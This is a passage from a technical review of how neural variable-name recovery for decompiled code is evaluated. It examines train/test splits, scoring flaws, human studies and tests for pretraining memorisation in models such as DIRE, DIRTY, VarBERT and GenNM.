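Leaving out every variable with a missing name would raise VarBERT's score by about four points, still well short of the 50.0% it gets when the data is split by function. Missing names therefore account for roughly a fifth of the loss. This estimate is rough because Xu and colleagues used a smaller sample of binaries for the split by function, but it would have to be far off for missing names to explain the loss.

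DIRTY, which also builds names from pieces, lost about the same share of its correct names as VarBERT when Pal and colleagues tested both on the same data. Its accuracy fell from 18.6% when the data was split by function to 13.2% when it was split by binary, a loss of 29% of its correct names, compared with 27% for VarBERT. DIRTY's drop was smaller in percentage points, at 5.4 against VarBERT's 13.5, because it had fewer correct names to begin with. DIRTY's figures exclude credit for variables that no developer had named.

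Most of the loss must therefore involve names that the models could have output but didn't. For example, VarBERT may well have `clos` in its list but predict a more common name unless it has been trained on other functions from the same project. Near-duplicates within a program probably contribute too, since Pal and colleagues removed only exact copies.

### When a binary is a single source file

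The unseen scores of DIRE and DIRTY may still have this problem, even though Lacomis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues kept binaries whole from the start. Over 90% of DIRE's binaries were object files. Pal and colleagues trace this to the tool that built both data sets, which mostly compiled each source file separately and didn't link the results into finished programs.

A finished program can contain tens, hundreds or thousands of object files. Keeping each object file whole keeps the functions of one source file together, but the program's other files can go into any of the three sets. With DIRE's proportions, a program with 50 source files would have about 40 in the training set, five in the development set and five in the test set.

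Splitting by object file keeps a program's names from appearing in both the training and test sets only if each name is used in a single source file. Sorting the test functions into seen and unseen doesn't solve this, because a function counts as seen only if the training set contains a copy of it, not if it contains other functions from the same program. DIRE's 35.3% and DIRTY's 36.9% on unseen functions are therefore probably higher than they would have been if all of each finished program had been kept on one side of the split.

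This also makes it harder to compare papers. Pal and colleagues compare VarBERT's 54.01% with DIRTY's 36.9% and conclude that VarBERT generalises better. The first figure comes from a split by function, and the second comes from different data, split mostly by source file. When they tested both models on the same data, VarBERT still led under both splits, but its lead was about eight points smaller when the data was split by binary than when it was split by function.

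### Addresses that give away names

Xu and colleagues describe a more mechanical leak. Decompilers usually name a global variable, which every function in a program can use, after its address. In their example, two functions in a program use a variable that the decompiler calls `qword_409abc`. If one of the functions is in the training set, the model can learn that the variable's original name is `message`. It can then predict the same name in the other function without relying on how the code uses the variable.

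The same thing could happen indirectly with local variables. If a training function passes variables called `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen` to a function that the decompiler calls `sub_40197A`, a model could give those names to whatever a test function passes to `sub_40197A`. The association would be useless in another program, where that address would belong to some other function.

Xu and colleagues argue from an example and don't measure the leak, so its share of the 20-point loss is unknown. An experiment could measure the leak by keeping the split by function but replacing the addresses with numbers that restart in every function. Dramko and colleagues already replace function names with `func` and a number. This removes the address, but the number could provide the same sort of clue if each function kept its number throughout a program.

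### Splitting by project

A split by binary can still put programs from the same project in both the training and test sets. Bibutils, a set of tools for converting bibliographies, includes two small programs, `xml2ris` and `xml2end`, that do little more than call a shared library. Xu and colleagues found both programs and the library in VarCorpus, the data set built for VarBERT.

They therefore kept binaries whole and scored the test programs separately based on whether the model had trained on another binary from the same project. The scores are again the precision of the pieces of each name.

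| Data set | Model | Project in training set | Project not in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of DIRTY's | VarBERT | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| | ReSym | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| | GenNM | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| Filtered version of VarCorpus | VarBERT | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| | ReSym | 34.2% | 23.5% |
| | GenNM | 44.7% | 29.5% |

GenNM scores 41.2% overall on VarCorpus, with 44.7% on variables from familiar projects and 29.5% on variables from unfamiliar ones. If *p* is the share of test variables from familiar projects, then 44.7*p* + 29.5(1 − *p*) = 41.2, so *p* is about 77%. The scores of VarBERT and ReSym give the same value. On the other data set, *p* is about 47%. The headline results on VarCorpus therefore mostly measure performance on familiar projects.

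Near-duplicates are unlikely to explain much of the difference, because Xu and colleagues removed test functions whose text was more than 90% similar to that of a training function. But the two groups contain different projects, and the familiar ones may be easier. Projects that produce many binaries are more likely to be in the training set, and they may be unusual in other ways.

Dramko and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each GitHub repository whole and using MinHash to find repositories with similar text. They explain that MinHash is needed because a copy of a training project could otherwise end up in the test set under another name. They also split by project because a model could otherwise learn a project's types and conventions from some of its functions and apply them to the others, even if no function occurred twice. This split also deals with the object-file problem, since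 all the files of a project stay on the same side.

To show how much splitting by project matters, Dramko and colleagues cite a finding that name-prediction results are inflated by 200–300% without it. The figure comes from the 2023 paper on HexT5, a model by Xiong and colleagues that infers names and other information from stripped binaries. Taken literally, it means that scores triple or quadruple. The effects in the experiments by Xu and colleagues are smaller. GenNM scores 52% higher on familiar projects than on unfamiliar ones, and VarBERT 56% higher. Even a split by function gives scores only 112% and 139% higher than those on unfamiliar projects. The original finding may have been scores two to three times as high, which would be an inflation of 100–200% and much closer to these results. Dramko and colleagues don't give the scores behind the figure, so it isn't a sound basis for correcting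 other results.

### Three settings for function names

The clearest comparison of splits comes from a related task, predicting function names instead of variable names. In *BLens*, Benoit, Wang and colleagues (2024) used functions from more than 3,000 Debian packages and treated each package as a project. They calculated an F1 score from the words in each name.

BLens scored 0.772 when the data was split by binary. (The abstract gives 0.79, which is for a version trained on a different selection of functions.) It scored 0.460 when the data was split by project, and 0.32 in a strict setting that also removed components shared between projects.

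The scores for single words show that splitting by binary or by project still leaves connections between the training and test data. When the data was split by binary, BLens had an F1 score of 0.993 on the word `reiser`. Functions for the ReiserFS file system have names beginning with `reiser4`, and three binaries in the data share some of these functions. When the data was split by project, BLens was still nearly perfect on `ocaml`, because the data includes about 80 OCaml libraries as separate projects, and three projects contain the source code of OCaml's standard library. The strict setting is meant to remove such connections.

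When Benoit and colleagues split the data by project instead of by binary, the share of BLens's predicted words that were correct fell from 91.7% to 65.5%, and the share of words in the developers' function names that it found fell from 66.6% to 35.4%. BLens stops adding words to a name when its confidence drops below a threshold, so it leaves out more words on unfamiliar projects. An analyst would probably prefer this to a confident wrong name.

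Part of the last drop, from 0.460 to 0.32, may come from the scoring. In the first two settings, Benoit and colleagues automatically count as correct 20 functions that ordinary program analysis can identify. They don't list the strict setting among those where this rule applies. If it doesn't apply there, the score would fall even if BLens did equally well on all the other functions.

The split may also affect which system looks better. When the data was split by binary, an older system called SymLM scored 0.704 and another, XFL, scored 0.625. When it was split by project, XFL scored slightly higher, with 0.295 to SymLM's 0.277. This is only a hint that SymLM relied more on familiar projects, because the two systems could not process all the same functions.

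### A recent split by project

Some newer work on decompilation splits the data by project. Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, trained a language model to turn obfuscated programs, which are deliberately made hard to read, back into C. They divided 362,647 functions by project, 287,790 for training and 74,857 for testing, to stop the model from using what it had learned about a project when tested on that project's functions. A function counts as correct if the model's version compiles and passes its tests.

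The researchers trained LLM4Decompile, an existing decompilation model, for one pass through the training functions. The share of correct functions rose from 58.1% to 77.1% when they chose, from up to 100 attempts, the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Because of the split, they describe their results as an approximation of how well the model generalises across projects.

That is a fair description of the 19-point gain, with two reservations. Mächtle and colleagues mention removing empty and trivial functions, but they don't mention removing copies shared between projects, a step Dramko and colleagues consider necessary even when the data is split by project. The split Mächtle and colleagues used also covers only this last round of training, not the code LLM4Decompile was trained on earlier.

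### Which split supports which claim?

| What stays whole | What test and training functions can still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A program's names, types and addresses | Accuracy on the rest of a program that the model has partly trained on |
| Binary (a finished program or library) | A project's names and types | Accuracy on a new program from a familiar project |
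| Project | Libraries, copied code and conventions | Accuracy on a program from a new project |
| Project, with shared components removed | General programming habits | Accuracy on code with no close relatives in the training set |

A split by function tests a situation that few analysts face, since they rarely get to train a model on half of the program they want to read. A split by binary is more useful. Xu and colleagues give the example of analysing malware with a model trained on the same group's earlier programs. For most other work, Benoit and colleagues consider a split by project more realistic, because reverse engineers usually work on projects they haven't seen before.

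The strict setting is the best test of generalisation, but it underestimates how useful a model will be to an analyst. Real programs reuse code, as Benoit and colleagues acknowledge, so even a new project will contain some components that were in the model's training data. The strict setting removes all of these from the test.

Stricter splits also need more data. *Idioms* has 154,301 training functions, less than a tenth of the 1,668,544 in DIRTY's data, although much of that difference comes from removing duplicates and from other processing. Splitting by project doesn't discard any functions by itself, but it makes the test set less informative than its size suggests, because functions from one project tend to be easy or hard together. A standard formula gives the number of independent functions that would provide the same precision:

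effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of test functions, *m* is the number from each project, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a project, from 0 (no more alike than results from different projects) to 1 (identical). With 2,000 functions from 40 projects and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective number is about 340. The margin of error is then nearly two and a half times as wide as for 2,000 independent functions, and a few unusual projects can determine which of two similar models scores higher. Repeating the experiment with different projects in the test set reduces this risk but requires retraining the model each time.

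Comparing familiar and unfamiliar projects takes much less work. Xu and colleagues needed only one trained model for both columns of their table, because they held out whole binaries and sorted them by project afterwards. Anyone who has split a data set by binary and recorded which project each binary came from can do the same with existing predictions.

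## How can the scoring mislead even when the split is clean?

Keeping test functions out of the training set doesn't make them comparable with the functions the model trained on. DIRE's accuracy was 50 points higher on seen functions than on unseen ones, but some of that gap may be because the functions people copy are easier to name.

### Are seen functions easier to name?

Seen functions in DIRTY's data have about a quarter fewer variables each than unseen ones. Their variable names are probably more common too, since every copy of a function adds its names to the training data again. DIRE does far better on common names than on rare ones.

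The two groups may also cover different subjects. Dramko and colleagues point out that some fields are much better represented on GitHub than others, so a model may learn to favour the names used in those fields. In their tests on unseen functions, accuracy was 43.9% for embedded software and 16.6% for graphics. If 80% of the variables in the seen group came from embedded software and 20% from graphics, and the unseen group had the reverse mix, a model with these accuracies and no memory of any function would score 38% on the seen group and 22% on the unseen group. The real mix is unknown and surely less extreme, but a difference in subject alone could produce a gap of several points.

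For types, Chen and colleagues provide a useful check on whether seen and unseen functions are equally difficult. Always guessing the most common type for a variable's size is right 23.5% of the time in seen functions and 23.8% in unseen ones, and Hex-Rays also does about equally well on both. A similar check for names would give every variable the most common name for its type and compare accuracy between the two groups. This rule would get only the easiest names right, so equal scores would be weak evidence of equal difficulty, but the check would take very little work.

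A stronger control would match each unseen function with a seen one of similar length and subject, whose names are about as common. Even this only removes the differences that somebody thought to measure. Testing the same functions with and without exposure removes them all. For example, researchers could train model A on one half of a collection and model B on the other, then test both on functions that occur in only one half:

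effect of exposure = ½ × [(A − B on functions only A saw) + (B − A on functions only B saw)]

Each letter stands for that model's accuracy. Every function is compared with itself, so its difficulty cancels out. If A is simply the better model, the first difference rises and the second falls by about the same amount.

In a small experiment, Asjad compared 25 textbook functions, which language models have probably seen, with 20 new ones of similar length, nesting and number of variables. The language model's names were closer in meaning to the developer's than Ghidra's placeholders were, by 0.144 on the textbook functions and 0.077 on the new ones. Both tests Asjad had chosen in advance gave a p-value of about 0.08, so the result is inconclusive by those tests. A third method gave a 95% interval that just excluded zero, but Asjad declined to switch to it after seeing the data. The difference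 between the two groups was 0.067, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.100 or more.

Asjad matched the functions on the shape of their code but not on how easily a reader could guess the names, and knew the hypothesis when writing the new ones, so even a clear result would have left some doubt. The scrambling test in the same paper compares each function with itself, but it removes clues from the input rather than removing the function from the training data. No one has yet measured how much of DIRE's 50-point gap comes from memorisation.

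### Errors in the answer key

A score also depends on whether the names that researchers treat as correct belong to those variables. Pal and colleagues took 5,000 functions from each of three data sets and measured the share of variables that had a developer-chosen name. The share was 56% in DIRE's data, 62% in DIRTY's and 75% in VarBERT's data set, VarCorpus.

Many decompiled variables never had a name in the source, so these percentages are not error rates. But Pal and colleagues argue that the decompiler should add such variables at a similar rate everywhere, so the lower shares suggest that the matching step missed some names. If 75% is the true share, DIRE's data lacks about a quarter of the names it should have, and DIRTY's about a sixth. This estimate is rough because the three data sets contain different programs, and VarCorpus may also lack some names.

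A wrong name in the answer key causes a good prediction to be counted as an error. Missing names affect scores less directly, because DIRE's score leaves out variables that have none. This doesn't bias the score if those variables are typical, but it inflates the score if they are harder to predict than the rest.

Compiler optimisation makes this worse. Pal and colleagues found that both decompilers often lose developers' names in optimised programs, even with debug information present. They fixed the problem for Hex-Rays, but Ghidra frequently merges variables that the developer kept separate. A merged variable counts as having no developer's name. VarBERT's 54.5% on moderately optimised Ghidra output therefore covers only the variables that kept a name, although an analyst has to understand the others too.

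### Credit for doing nothing

Keeping variables without a developer's name in the test causes a bigger problem. Pal and colleagues found that DIRTY's evaluation counted a prediction of `v2` as correct when the answer key also had `v2`, so the model got credit for leaving a placeholder name unchanged.

| Test data | DIRTY, with this credit | DIRTY, without it | VarBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarCorpus subset, split by function | 38.00% | 18.55% | 50.70% |
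| VarCorpus subset, split by binary | 32.65% | 13.15% | 37.17% |
| DIRTY's data, repeats removed | 54.06% | 37.15% | 51.02% |

In the last row, DIRTY seems to beat VarBERT by three points, but without the credit it loses by almost 14. The correction appears only in a footnote, while the paper's main tables and text use the higher scores.

The size of the correction makes sense given the shares of named variables. If a quarter of the variables in VarCorpus have no developer's name, a program that returned its input unchanged would score 25% under this rule. On DIRTY's data it would score about 38%. DIRTY's 38.00% in the first row is what we would expect if it left about 96% of the placeholders alone and named 18.55% of the other variables correctly:

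0.25 × 96.4 + 0.75 × 18.55 ≈ 38.0

The correction also nearly eliminates the reported benefit of removing repeats. Pal and colleagues write that DIRTY's accuracy improved from 36.9% on unseen functions in the original data to 54.06% on the cleaned data, but the corrected figure for the cleaned data is 37.15%. It isn't clear whether the original 36.9% also includes credit for placeholders. If it does, DIRTY's real accuracy on new code was lower than the published figure.

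The corrected 18.55% also puts DIRTY far behind DIRE, which scored 35.94% on the same split, even though DIRTY did better in every comparison of the two in the DIRTY paper. The small training set of 400,000 functions may have hurt DIRTY more. Whatever the reason, the first two rows are a poor guide to how good DIRTY can be.

Recognising that a variable had no name in the source is still useful, because the analyst then knows that the decompiler introduced it. VarBERT predicts this separately and is right about 80% to 90% of the time. Scoring this ability separately from name prediction avoids the problem.

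### Near misses

Exact match has the opposite fault, because it rejects useful names. When developers had written `buffer`, VarBERT predicted `buffer` 59.2% of the time and `buf` another 9.2%. Counting `buf` as correct would raise its accuracy on these variables to 68.4%. In a function from the emulator QEMU, VarBERT got two of three names right and called the third `enable` instead of `enabled`.

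Exact match also counts it as an error when a model declines to name a variable. VarBERT can output a marker meaning that no name in its list fits, and it did so for 13.3% of the variables that developers had called `position`. The marker is less helpful than `pos` but less harmful than a misleading name.

*Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) uses a variant that leaves out very common names, such as `i`, `ret` and `len`. This stops a model from earning most of its score on loop counters, but `buf` for `buffer` still counts as a miss. The metric also compares the set of names in the original function with the set in the decompiled one, so a model that gave two correct names to the wrong variables would not be penalised.

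Predicting `len` instead of `length` gives a character error rate of 50%, which seems reasonable for an abbreviation that programmers know well. But predicting `size` instead of `length` gives 100%, the same as a six-letter word that shares no letters with `length`. Predicting `maximum` instead of `minimum` gives 29%, the same as predicting `minimal`, even though `maximum` means the opposite of `minimum`.

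### Comparing meanings with VarCLR

In *VarCLR*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) tried to measure meaning instead. They reasoned that when a developer renames a variable without changing much else, the old and new names probably mean the same thing. They collected 66,855 such pairs from small edits in 568 C# projects and trained a neural network to turn each name into a vector, a list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two names as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

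Training reduces this loss for each pair:

loss = −log[exp(*s*/τ) ÷ Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)]

Here *s* is the similarity between the old name and its replacement, and the sum runs over the replacements in all the pairs processed together, including the right one. The loss is small only if the old name is closer to its own replacement than to the others. The constant τ is 0.05, so a 0.1 lead in similarity multiplies the weight of the right replacement by about seven. The loss therefore pushes apart names that merely occur together, such as `minimum` and `maximum`.

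Chen and colleagues had VarCLR search a pool of 208,434 names for the five closest to a given name. The table compares some of the results with the character error rate.

| Developer's name | Other name | Character error rate | VarCLR's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minText` | `maxText` | 29% | Third |
| `minText` | `minContent` | 71% | Second |
| `miny` | `minx` | 25% | Not in the first five |
| `miny` | `ymin` | 50% | First |

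In both cases VarCLR rates the name with the closer meaning higher, while the character error rate favours the other. VarCLR isn't perfect, since it still ranks `maxText` third out of more than 200,000 names. On the 167 pairs where developers agreed most, its similarity scores have a rank correlation of 0.53 with the developers' ratings, compared with 0.32 for edit distance. VarCLR is therefore clearly better, but still a rough guide to what people consider similar.

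Similarity scores of this kind also need a baseline, because unrelated names don't score zero. Asjad used a general-purpose text model to compare names and found that pairs of unrelated names written by developers averaged 0.306, while synonyms that a reviewer would accept averaged 0.428. A score of 0.367 is therefore halfway between the two averages, though it looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, the VarCLR scores of about 55 out of 100 for DIRE's wrong names mean little until we know how VarCLR scores unrelated names.

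Another option is to use a language model as a judge, as *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) does, and show it the developer's names. Such judges may rank systems correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. Asjad had a language model and one human volunteer rate the clarity of names on a five-point scale. The improvement over Ghidra's placeholders was 2.55 points in the human's ratings and 3.55 in the model's.

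### Do predicted names help people?

All these measures compare a prediction with the developer's name, but an analyst wants to understand the program. Pal and colleagues tested whether predicted names help with this in a study of 34 students trained in reverse engineering, of whom 27 finished. Each read 13 decompiled functions, some with VarBERT's names and some with placeholders, and chose the best of four descriptions of what each function did. They were right 66.67% of the time with predicted names and 55.49% without, and averaged 110 seconds rather than 124.

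The researchers picked the functions at random from those that met certain conditions, including that VarBERT had named at least 75% of the variables correctly. VarBERT's average accuracy is about 54%, or 45% when the data is split by binary. If each name had an independent 54% chance of being right, about 37% of functions with four variables would meet the 75% condition, and 20% of those with eight.

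The study therefore supports the claim that mostly correct names help readers, but it can't show that VarBERT helps with a typical function, where wrong names may cancel out the benefit of the right ones. An analyst can't apply the same filter, because they would need the source code to know which names are right.

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, selected functions without regard to whether DIRTY's names were correct. Forty participants, mostly students, answered questions about four functions, with or without those names and DIRTY's types. DIRTY made no significant difference to correctness or speed. The estimated effect on correctness was slightly negative, with a 95% interval from a 41% reduction in the odds of a right answer to a 45% increase. In Pal and colleagues' study the odds rose by about 60%. The choice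 of functions is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the studies, but chance or the different tools could also account for it.

DIRTY's wrong names misled many participants on one of the four functions. This function walks through a tree and calls a second function, passed as an argument, on each node. DIRTY gave that argument the uninformative name `e` and gave the next argument a name and type that suggested a comparison function. Almost everyone who saw the plain Hex-Rays output matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong. Those who answered correctly had generally checked how the code used each argument. Participants still preferred DIRTY's names to placeholders, so asking users whether they like a tool won't reveal this problem.

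Yang and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that the usual similarity measures, including VarCLR, don't predict how well people understand the code. Each measure gives one score per function, so the comparison rests on four functions, which also differed in difficulty. VarCLR and two other measures have identical correlations with the time people took, presumably because they rank the four functions in the same order. A proper test would need dozens of functions, each shown with good names to some readers and bad names to others.

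## Does a held-out set still work for models pretrained on public code?

DIRE and DIRTY learned only from their own training sets, so searching those sets was enough to show whether they could have memorised a test function. Newer models are first trained on other code. VarBERT began with ordinary source code, and GenNM builds on CodeGemma or CodeLlama, general code models already trained on huge amounts of code.

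A test function can be absent from the fine-tuning data (the decompiled functions used in the final stage of training) even though its source code, including the developer's variable names, was in the pretraining data. This is called pretraining exposure. A check that covers only the fine-tuning data will count such a function as unseen.

### From memorised source to a correct name

Pretraining exposure leads to a correct name by a longer route than ordinary memorisation:

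1. In pretraining, the model stores a source function with its variable names.
2. In fine-tuning, it learns how decompiled code corresponds to source code.
3. In the test, it matches the decompiled function to the stored source and outputs the stored names.

The third step often fails because little of the source survives stripping. The source of `grecs_print_value` sets `clos.fmtfun` to `file_fmt` and `clos.data` to `fp`. After stripping, these lines become `v3[0] = sub_D551` and `v3[1] = a3`. Many C functions put two values in a structure and pass it on, so even a model that had memorised the source would have little to recognise it by.

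Other functions contain more clues, such as error messages, unusual constants and calls to well-known libraries. Some data sets even keep function names. In DIRTY's data, a function from the emulator QEMU keeps its name, `qemu_clock_enable`, and Pal and colleagues found the original source from the decompiled code. A model that had memorised the source could also match the decompiled code to it. VarBERT's pretraining data came from Debian, which packages QEMU, so VarBERT may have trained on this function. It predicted `enable` where the developer had written `enabled`, which is weak evidence that it wasn't reproducing the source from memory.

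Pretraining can also help a model that doesn't recall the function itself, if the model learned the project's abbreviations from the rest of the source. Some projects that counted as new to GenNM may therefore have been familiar from pretraining.

### What VarBERT's overlap check would miss

Pal and colleagues checked whether VarBERT's pretraining data, from Debian packages, overlapped with its test functions, from Gentoo packages. They counted a possible duplicate when both the package name and function name matched. This gave an overlap of 2.54%, which they call an upper bound. The matching pairs differed by 339 characters on average, and the team concluded that the two collections do not overlap.

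If 2.54% really were an upper bound, exposure could explain very little. Recalling every name in those functions would add about two and a half points at most, while pretraining raised VarBERT's accuracy by 14.6 points. But the check would miss several kinds of duplicate:

- The two distributions sometimes give a package different names. Apache's web server is `apache2` in Debian and `apache` in Gentoo.
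- Developers copy functions into other projects, and sometimes rename them.
- Pal and colleagues had already removed duplicates within each collection. If three packages contain the same function, each collection keeps only one copy. If the choice is random, the package names will match only one time in three.

A large edit distance isn't evidence that the source was missing from the pretraining data either, because it compares source code with decompiled code. These differ a great deal even when they come from the same function, as `grecs_print_value` shows. A large distance does make recognition less likely.

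Pal and colleagues also point out that researchers generally accept this kind of overlap. The language model BERT, for example, was trained on Wikipedia, and common tests of it use questions about Wikipedia articles. But source code contains the exact names that the model must predict in the test, whereas a Wikipedia article doesn't come with the test questions and their answers marked. VarBERT's pretraining also included restoring those names.

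A better check would use MinHash to search the pretraining data for text similar to the source code of each test function. Researchers could retrieve that source code because debug information normally records the file and line where each function begins.

### How GenNM and Idioms treat exposure

Xu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from GenNM's test data by comparing the test functions only with the fine-tuning data. They don't discuss what the base models, CodeGemma and CodeLlama, had already trained on. One of the paper's two data sets comes from GitHub projects created between 2012 and 2022 with at least 20 stars, and projects like these are likely to be in the training data of any general code model.

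The version of GenNM built on CodeGemma scored 59.7% on the near-copies that were removed from that data set and 35.8% on the functions that were kept. A near-copy in the fine-tuning data may therefore raise the score by as much as 24 points, though the copied functions may also be easier. Having only the source in pretraining should help less, but the paper's results don't show how much less.

Exposure to source code alone doesn't seem to produce good names. On functions from the same data set, GPT-4 scored 11 points below GenNM, and CodeLlama-70B, a larger relative of one of GenNM's base models, scored 15 points below, though both had probably trained on much of the same source code. Fine-tuning clearly helped GenNM, but perhaps partly by teaching it to connect decompiled code with source it had already memorised.

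In *Idioms*, Dramko and colleagues consider the risk from pretraining small because there is little decompiled code on the internet, and even less paired with its source. This is a good argument for a model that has only been pretrained. It is weaker after fine-tuning, because their training functions teach the model the link between decompiled code and source that was missing before. One of their five base models, LLM4Decompile, had also already been trained on decompiled code.

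Their results do limit how much the models could have recalled. The best model got 19.3% of variable names right on their data, so it correctly recalled at most that share. Exposure could still account for a large part of it.

*The CodeInverter Suite* (2025), which presents another decompilation model, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully audit the pretraining data of models such as GPT-4o. It relies instead on a comparison with LLM4Decompile, which started from the same base model and so had the same pretraining exposure. This is a sensible way to test a new training method, but it assumes that both models make equal use of what they memorised. A method that helps a model understand decompiled code may also help it recognise familiar functions.

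### Testing on newer code

Code written after a model's training cut-off (the date its training data ends) cannot have been in that data. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) applies this idea to decompilation with a test set that includes binaries from GitHub repositories published in 2025 or later.

A repository's age doesn't establish the age of its code, since a new repository can contain old code copied from elsewhere and an old one can contain new code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about tests based on bug reports, where the repository may be years older than the report. The relevant date is when the function first appeared anywhere, and finding that date requires searching older code. Even then, a company may have had private access to the code before it was published.

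Test sets also go out of date as new models appear. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Anthropic's current models have a cut-off of June 2026, so a test set for them can contain only a few months of code. Some companies add newer data after pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. DeepSeek and Qwen state no cut-off in the sources the review examined.

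A held-out set is easier to build for name recovery because the models it uses are older. GenNM builds on CodeLlama, released in 2023, and CodeGemma, released in 2024, so researchers could test it on two years of newer code without retraining it.

A model may do worse on newer problems because it memorised the older ones or because the newer ones are harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks from before and after its training cut-off. Its success rate fell from 52.0% on the older tasks to 32.8% on the newer ones in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. The rate stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. Harder tasks should have lowered the scores in all four languages, unless GPT-4o was already solving only the easiest tasks in OCaml and Haskell. The comparison therefore makes memorisation more likely but doesn't prove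 it.

The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden fall in the scores of six recent models on competitive programming problems. But for each year, it plotted the average score on all problems from that year onwards, which smooths out sudden changes. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems in each of three years and 40% in the fourth, with the same number of problems each year. The plotted scores would be 55%, 53%, 50% and 40%, so a sudden drop of 20 points would look like a decline over three steps, none larger than 10 points.

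*Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the cut-off either. It tested two models with different cut-offs from each of four developers, using mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period. The paper questions whether before-and-after comparisons reliably indicate exposure. Training on the material behind a question may not help a model answer it. The same could be true of decompiled code, where a model may have memorised the source but fail to recognise it in that form.

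### Asking a model what it remembers

Researchers can also withhold the information a model needs and see whether it gives the right answer anyway. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix real bugs in public software projects. Given only the description of a bug, models could name the file that contained it up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for other projects.

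The 53% shows that a good guess is often possible without memorisation. The extra 23 points suggest that models know these projects from training, but they don't show whether the models memorised the particular bug fixes. This difference between the two best scores is also only a rough estimate of the typical effect.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a finer test. Human experts split each bug report into pieces and reveal them one at a time, starting with the most general. The model also gets the task's identification number, but no code. After each round, the experts check whether the model's answer contains task details they haven't yet revealed.

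Researchers could run a similar test for variable names by giving a model the names of a project and a function, and asking it to list the function's local variables. If it listed `clos` for `grecs_print_value`, it would probably have memorised the source. If it didn't, the result would be less informative, because a model may recall a name only when prompted with the surrounding code.

### Changing a familiar problem

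Another approach is to change a well-known problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Codex Hacks HackerRank* with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They used 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website for programming exercises. Codex solved 111 at the first attempt and the rest when given examples.

| Change to the problem | Problems | Original solution or new task solved |
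|---|---|---|
| Input and output format removed | 100 | 84 |
| Objective removed | 88 | 33 |
| Objective changed | 20 | 3 |

In the first two rows, success means that Codex solved the original problem, which is a sign of memorisation. The only information in one shortened prompt was that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, as the full problem required, and read the input in the right format.

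In the last row, success means solving the new problem, and Codex failed on 17 of the 20. For example, when the task changed from adding the elements of a set to multiplying them, Codex still added them.

These failures may not all come from memorised solutions. Codex also solved a problem that used the logical operation XOR but failed when Karmakar and colleagues replaced it with NAND or XNOR. That problem came from HumanEval, which OpenAI wrote itself and kept out of the training data. Codex may have failed because XOR is much more common in code, or because the other operations are harder. The prompts with missing information are therefore better evidence of memorisation than those with changed objectives. All these results are historical, since Codex is far weaker than current models.

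For name recovery, the change has to affect what the compiled program does, because the compiler discards variable names and renaming them in the source wouldn't help. Researchers could take a function that adds up an array in a variable called `sum`, make it multiply instead, and recompile it. A model that still answered `sum` might be recalling the original, or it might just prefer a common name. No developer chose names for the variables in the changed functions, so people would have to decide which names suit them.

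### How sharply does the output change?

A gentler version of this test makes small changes that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a model's performance falls abruptly when it depends on memorised text, and gradually when the model has learned something more general. They illustrate this with GPT-4o, whose ability to complete a Shakespeare poem collapsed after slight changes to the text, while its performance on a recent BBC article declined gradually.

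They tested eight open code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 19 benchmarks (standard test sets). They made five increasingly altered versions of each problem, by rephrasing it if it was in English or by giving random names to more and more variables if it was in code. They then measured:

sensitivity = largest drop in performance from one version to the next

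Suppose a model scores 0.90 on the original and 0.88, 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.30 on the altered versions. Its sensitivity is its largest single drop, which is 0.52 (from 0.88 to 0.36). A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in five equal steps loses as much overall, but its sensitivity is 0.12.

| Task | Benchmark | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Most benchmarks, most models | Below 0.4 |
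| | APPS, StarCoder only | About 0.8 |
| Writing tests | All three benchmarks | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing programs | Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| | Other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding security flaws | CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| | Other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |
| Summarising code | Both benchmarks | Below 0.3 |

Djiré and colleagues conclude that fears about leakage in Defects4J and CVEFixes may be exaggerated, because models show low sensitivity on both. They also think StarCoder may have memorised APPS. They describe its training data as including two code-writing benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, but StarCoder's sensitivity on CodeContest did not stand out, so the method gave a clear signal only for APPS.

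Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that a model doesn't understand the task well enough to cope with small changes. This may be why sensitivity is high for ConDefects, a set of faulty programs from 2023, and low for Defects4J, which dates from 2014 and has had far longer to spread through training data. If sensitivity mainly measured memorisation, we would expect it to be higher for Defects4J.

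Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model may have trained on so many copies of a problem that it recognises slightly altered versions too. Sensitivity can also be low because the model does badly on the original problem and has little performance to lose. For example, a model that labelled every program in CVEFixes as unsafe would have a sensitivity of zero whether or not it had memorised anything.

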